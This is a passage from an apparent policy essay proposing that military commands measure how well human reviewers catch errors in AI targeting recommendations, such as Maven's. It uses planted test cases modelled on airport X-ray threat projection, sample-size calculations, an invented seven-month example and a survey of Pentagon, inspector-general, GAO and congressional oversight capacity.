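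Airport security tests its screeners with false threats, an idea that Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and real bombs almost never do, so the false threats help maintain screeners' attention as well as measure it.

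Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on false threats reflect how well they find real ones, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in roughly three of every 100 bags. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items in their bags, and the screeners found 79 percent of these items. Screeners who did better on the false threats also did better on the real items. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average would find about 85 percent of the real items.

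Planted errors can predict performance on real ones, but they overstate it, since the screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items. A screener who catches 90 percent of planted threats may not catch 90 percent of real bombs.

One reason may be that the pictures look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw these problems in 65 percent of the images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent where it had added the threat to a bag. A screener who learns to recognise the editing can score well without getting better at finding guns.

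A targeting cell could avoid this by using its software's real mistakes. If a later investigation showed that a "launcher" was a farm truck, the original video, label and summary page would make a realistic test case. Another could pair an old database entry for a barracks with recent pictures that show a playground. Some cases should contain a launcher in footage that the software marked as empty, because the laboratory evidence suggests training does little to help people notice what a machine has missed.

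The examiners would need a steady supply of new cases. Peh and colleagues warn that a test item stops measuring what it used to once it circulates among the people who take the test. Officers talk to each other, so by the third exercise everyone may know about a case like the truck with the hay.

### Why a false target needs its own queue

Putting false targets into a working military system is riskier than showing false guns to airport screeners, because a missed false gun puts nothing dangerous on the aircraft. An officer who misses a false target has approved a strike on a farm truck. The software could cancel the order immediately, much as airport software reveals the false gun, but one fault in the cancelling step could kill the driver.

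A false target can do harm even if nobody strikes it. A commander might move a drone to watch it, or another headquarters might cite the sighting in a report that stays in circulation after the test ends.

Examiners should therefore plant false targets only in exercises, or in a separate queue with no connection to anyone who can fire a weapon. They should also give each false record a mark that reviewers can't see, so that examiners can find and delete every copy. Examiners can do more live testing in supply offices. They could put an absurd quantity into a draft order, provided that a person checks the order again before any truck leaves.

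The separate queue is safer but less realistic. Its reviewers know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which might make them careless, and that they are being tested, which might make them more careful than usual. An examiner can make the test more like real work by replaying an old shift on the ordinary screens at the ordinary pace, often enough that it becomes routine. Even then, the catch rate in a single test is an unreliable estimate of the catch rate in real work. The change between two similar tests is more informative, because the artificial setting affects both.

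The share of planted errors affects how realistic the test is. Suppose each reviewer must see eight planted errors, and a proper review takes ten minutes. If one case in 20 contains an error, each reviewer must review 160 cases, which takes more than three eight-hour shifts. If one case in five does, a single shift is enough, but reviewers will soon notice the unusual number of errors and check more carefully than they normally would. A test that resembles ordinary work therefore takes much longer, and commanders will be tempted to shorten it.

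### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch eight out of ten planted errors in January and six out of ten in July, the difference could easily be luck. The command can't tell from tests this small whether the share of errors caught has fallen from 80 to 60 percent.

By the usual convention, a test should have no more than a 5 percent chance of signalling a change when there was none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each period is approximately

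n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 78. A slightly more exact formula gives 82, so 80 planted errors in each period is a reasonable target. Detecting a smaller fall requires far more planted errors.

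| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |

A single headquarters can therefore hope to detect a collapse in its reviewers' attention, but not a gradual decline over a few months. If several headquarters used the same test cases, they could pool their results to detect a smaller decline across the group.

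The formula assumes that each planted error provides independent evidence, but eight answers from the same tired reviewer are partly correlated. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.1 between each one's answers, the number of planted errors needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1, from 80 to 136. Testing the same ten people both times removes much of this problem, because a reviewer who is always careless lowers both scores. The two tests must also be equally hard, which examiners can arrange by giving two groups the same two sets in opposite order, as in a withdrawal test.

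Scoring individuals takes more cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener gave a score good enough for a first indication. On average, it took 214 to reach the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. A targeting officer who saw one planted error per shift would need most of a year to reach 214, so it makes more sense to score the cell as a whole.

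Even a well-designed test is sometimes wrong. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop will miss one in five. And if 20 cells whose reviewers haven't changed each compare two tests, typically one cell will show a significant change by chance. A measured drop should therefore lead to a second, larger test before anyone loses a job. The test cases should also include recommendations known to be right, because otherwise a cell could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

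### A second look at real targets

A command can also estimate its reviewers' catch rate from real work. It takes a random sample of recommendations the reviewers have already decided on and gives the original material to another analyst, who can't see the software's label or the reviewer's decision.

Suppose the second analyst goes through 500 recommendations and finds 50 that are wrong, and the first reviewers had rejected 20 of those 50. The first reviewers then caught 40 percent of the errors that the second analyst found. Suppose they also rejected another 20 wrong recommendations that the second analyst missed, so they caught 40 errors in all. If those 40 are about 40 percent of all the errors, the sample contained about 100. The first reviewers and the second analyst together found 70, so they both missed about 30. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate fish populations.

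This estimate is probably too favourable to the reviewers, because both analysts will tend to miss what is hard for anyone to see, such as a well-disguised launcher. The estimate also assumes that the second analyst is right when the two disagree. But this method doesn't require anyone to invent false targets, and a second look before the strike can also save lives. There is often time for that with planned targets, but if a launcher will drive off within minutes, the second look has to come after the strike.

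### One cell over seven months

In this invented example, a targeting cell has ten reviewers who work eight-hour shifts. Every two months, examiners give them a test with 80 planted errors. In February, a new version of the software starts to produce more recommendations. In April, the enemy begins to disguise its vehicles, so the software makes more mistakes, but nobody in the cell knows that.

| | January | March | May | July |
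|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per reviewer per shift | 30 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Typical review time, in minutes | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reviews in which someone opened the video | 85% | 83% | 50% | 10% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 80 | 64 | 62 | 48 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 (unknown to the cell) | 50 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations approved per 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 27 | 60 |

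Review time is the first measure to change. By March it has fallen by a third, and with hundreds of reviews a day, a week of data is enough to make the drop clear. It doesn't yet show that anything is wrong. The reviewers still open the video and catch nearly as many planted errors as before, so they may just have become faster.

By May, reviewers do half the reviews without opening the video, and the catch rate has dropped to 60 percent, too large a fall to be chance. By July, workload no longer fully explains the problem. The queue is as long as it was in May, but reviewers spend only about three hours of each shift on reviews, down from five, so they have time to open the video and have stopped doing so.

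Suppose that in January an AI system makes 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and reviewers reject 40 of them. In July it makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and reviewers again reject 40. The approval rate is the same in both months, but the number of errors approved has risen from 10 to 60. A commander who watched only the approval rate would think the cell was still running well.

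A command that held planted tests only in January and July would have learned of the problem in July. With the logs, it would have had reason to ask questions in March and to hold an extra test in May. But the logs alone can mislead, so they are useful for raising early suspicion, which the catch rate can then confirm. If the new software had put the video on the summary page, nobody would have needed to open it separately. Review time and opened files would have fallen in the same way, while the planted errors caught stayed near 64.

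The cell's fallback would probably show no decline in seven months, because the reviewers all learned to judge footage before the new software arrived. A withdrawal test in July might go well, but a cell that worked this way for several years might do badly in one.

### What could spoil the measurements

People who know what an inspector counts will produce more of it. If the command measures the share of reviews in which the officer opened the video, officers can open every video for one second. Airport screening may have the same problem. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on false threats, and at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had just learned to recognise the pictures.

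The best protection is a set of measures that are hard to satisfy together without doing the work. An officer can open a file without reading it, but faking a high catch rate on new test cases takes about as much effort as checking properly. The airport's tests with real items in real bags had the same purpose, and Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep them even though performance on the false threats predicts their results. The people who write the test cases should also work for someone other than the commander whose cell they test, so that the commander can't ask for easy ones.

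Detailed logs also let superiors watch individual officers minute by minute. An officer who worries about a slow average may hurry through a difficult case, and one who fears blame for a missed error may reject too much. For most purposes the command needs only the figures for the whole cell. It could keep individual results for training and bar their use in promotion decisions. CSET suggests that officers responsible for AI in each unit document system flaws and user mistakes in reports modeled on the services' existing accident reports. These reports work only if people feel safe admitting mistakes.

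Some rules for checking reviewers can also protect them. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods. A headquarters could log the time since each reviewer's last break to help it work out how long its own reviewers should work without one.

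The Pentagon can fairly keep secret what share of the software's errors a cell catches, because an enemy who learned that it was only 40 percent would have good reason to invest in disguises. It has less reason to hide whether each command held a test this year, how many cases the test contained and whether the command met its own standard. Publishing those facts would show the public that someone was checking, without revealing to an enemy where the weakness was.

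Results from a quiet exercise may also not hold in a war, when reviewers are tired, their own side is taking casualties and their superiors want more strikes. Some reviewers might pay closer attention because the targets are real. The software can log the same things in both settings, which allows the two to be compared. Suppose reviewers in an exercise catch 80 percent of planted errors when they take ten minutes and 40 percent when they take three. If the typical review in a war takes three minutes, the command has good reason to worry, though the link between time and accuracy may be different in war. The command can test that link during the war by having some real targets reviewed a second time.

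### Who could do this now

The Pentagon's office of operational testing seems the natural choice to run a test with planted errors. Congress created it in 1983 after several weapons had failed in use or in testing, and it reports directly to both Congress and the defence secretary. It judges whether systems work when troops use them, so it could add planted errors to a test of Maven without changing its purpose.

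But in May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. Members of the two armed services committees wrote in August 2026, in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released, that its authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. They were quoting the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also show a partial recovery that the lawmakers left out, to 45 posts by January 2026. (The same tables add up to only 89 posts before the cuts, perhaps because they leave out some offices.)

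The office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On these figures, there were two or three programmes per post before the staff cuts and nearly four in early 2026. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office's acting director gave a more positive account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had "continued its mission to ensure adequate testing".

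Two of the losses would matter a great deal for a system like Maven. Staff told GAO that they went about two months without access to central test data, which a contractor manages. They also have too little secure workspace for classified programmes, and much of Maven runs on secret and top-secret networks. Fast-moving software may get no oversight from the office at all. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and the lawmakers' letter.

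The public can see less of the office's work than it used to. The lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had taken all the unclassified annual reports off the office's website by the end of July 2026. They asked for an explanation by 26 August.

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) is in a better legal position, and it has already examined Maven. In September 2024, it announced a joint evaluation with the mapping agency's own inspector general of how effectively the agency had integrated the programme (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024). The report came out 17 months later, in February 2026, but it is classified, and DoD OIG offers no redacted version. DoD OIG's public record, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, shows that the inspectors made one recommendation, which is also classified and still open.

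Outsiders therefore know that inspectors found something to correct, but not whether it concerned human review, computer security or office procedures. On 29 June 2026 the inspector general began checking what had become of this and other AI recommendations. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the memo for that work, cites the law that gives inspectors access to the people and materials they consider necessary. That access would cover review times and logs of opened files. The inspectors plan to work at three Pentagon offices and the mapping agency. They can add other sites, but their list doesn't include Central Command or any other headquarters that chooses targets.

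They also have experience with the kind of data connections Maven depends on. An audit of Advana, a Pentagon platform that collects data from 437 other systems, found that the AI office had not put several required controls on the connections, MeriTalk reported. A similar audit of Maven could trace a sample of targets back to their source files and measure how old the records were when an officer approved the targets. It might have found the outdated entry for the school in Minab if the sample had included it. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* describes another evaluation, which covers how the National Security Agency has brought AI into its work on intercepted communications.

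GAO can track spending and staffing. Its April 2026 report on how federal agencies buy AI, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, urges them to collect and apply lessons from past purchases. GAO's auditors would be well placed to check whether the fallback is funded, by asking what it costs to keep each system that Maven replaced and how many people can still use it. Checking whether officers open the video is further from the auditors' usual work, but Congress could ask them to audit a command's own tests.

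Congress can also demand the numbers itself. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act increased its oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, but that leaves Maven in the same gap as before. The proposals for 2027 go further. The Senate's defence bill includes the incident store and the skills assessment. The intelligence bill has measures on AI in decisions with "potentially lethal consequences", according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Kelly's office. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put strong safeguards into the defence bill. An incident store records failures after they happen, so to get a warning, Congress would have to ask each command for its catch rate, the number of test cases behind it and the result of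 its last withdrawal test.

Allies can start testing without waiting for the United States. NATO has its own version of Maven and could test its own reviewers. The results could show whether the display makes errors easy to miss, though not how American officers behave. A smaller ally could add its own test cases to a shared collection, which would also ease the shortage of new ones.

All of these bodies would need data from the software. When DefenseScoop asked Palantir about Maven, the company referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer. Palantir may be able to calculate every user's review times in an afternoon, but it sells the product, so it has little reason to publish an unflattering trend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make monitoring a condition of purchase. A contract could require the supplier to record when a reviewer receives, opens and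 decides each case, to keep those records when the model changes, and to give them to inspectors in a form they can read without the supplier's help.
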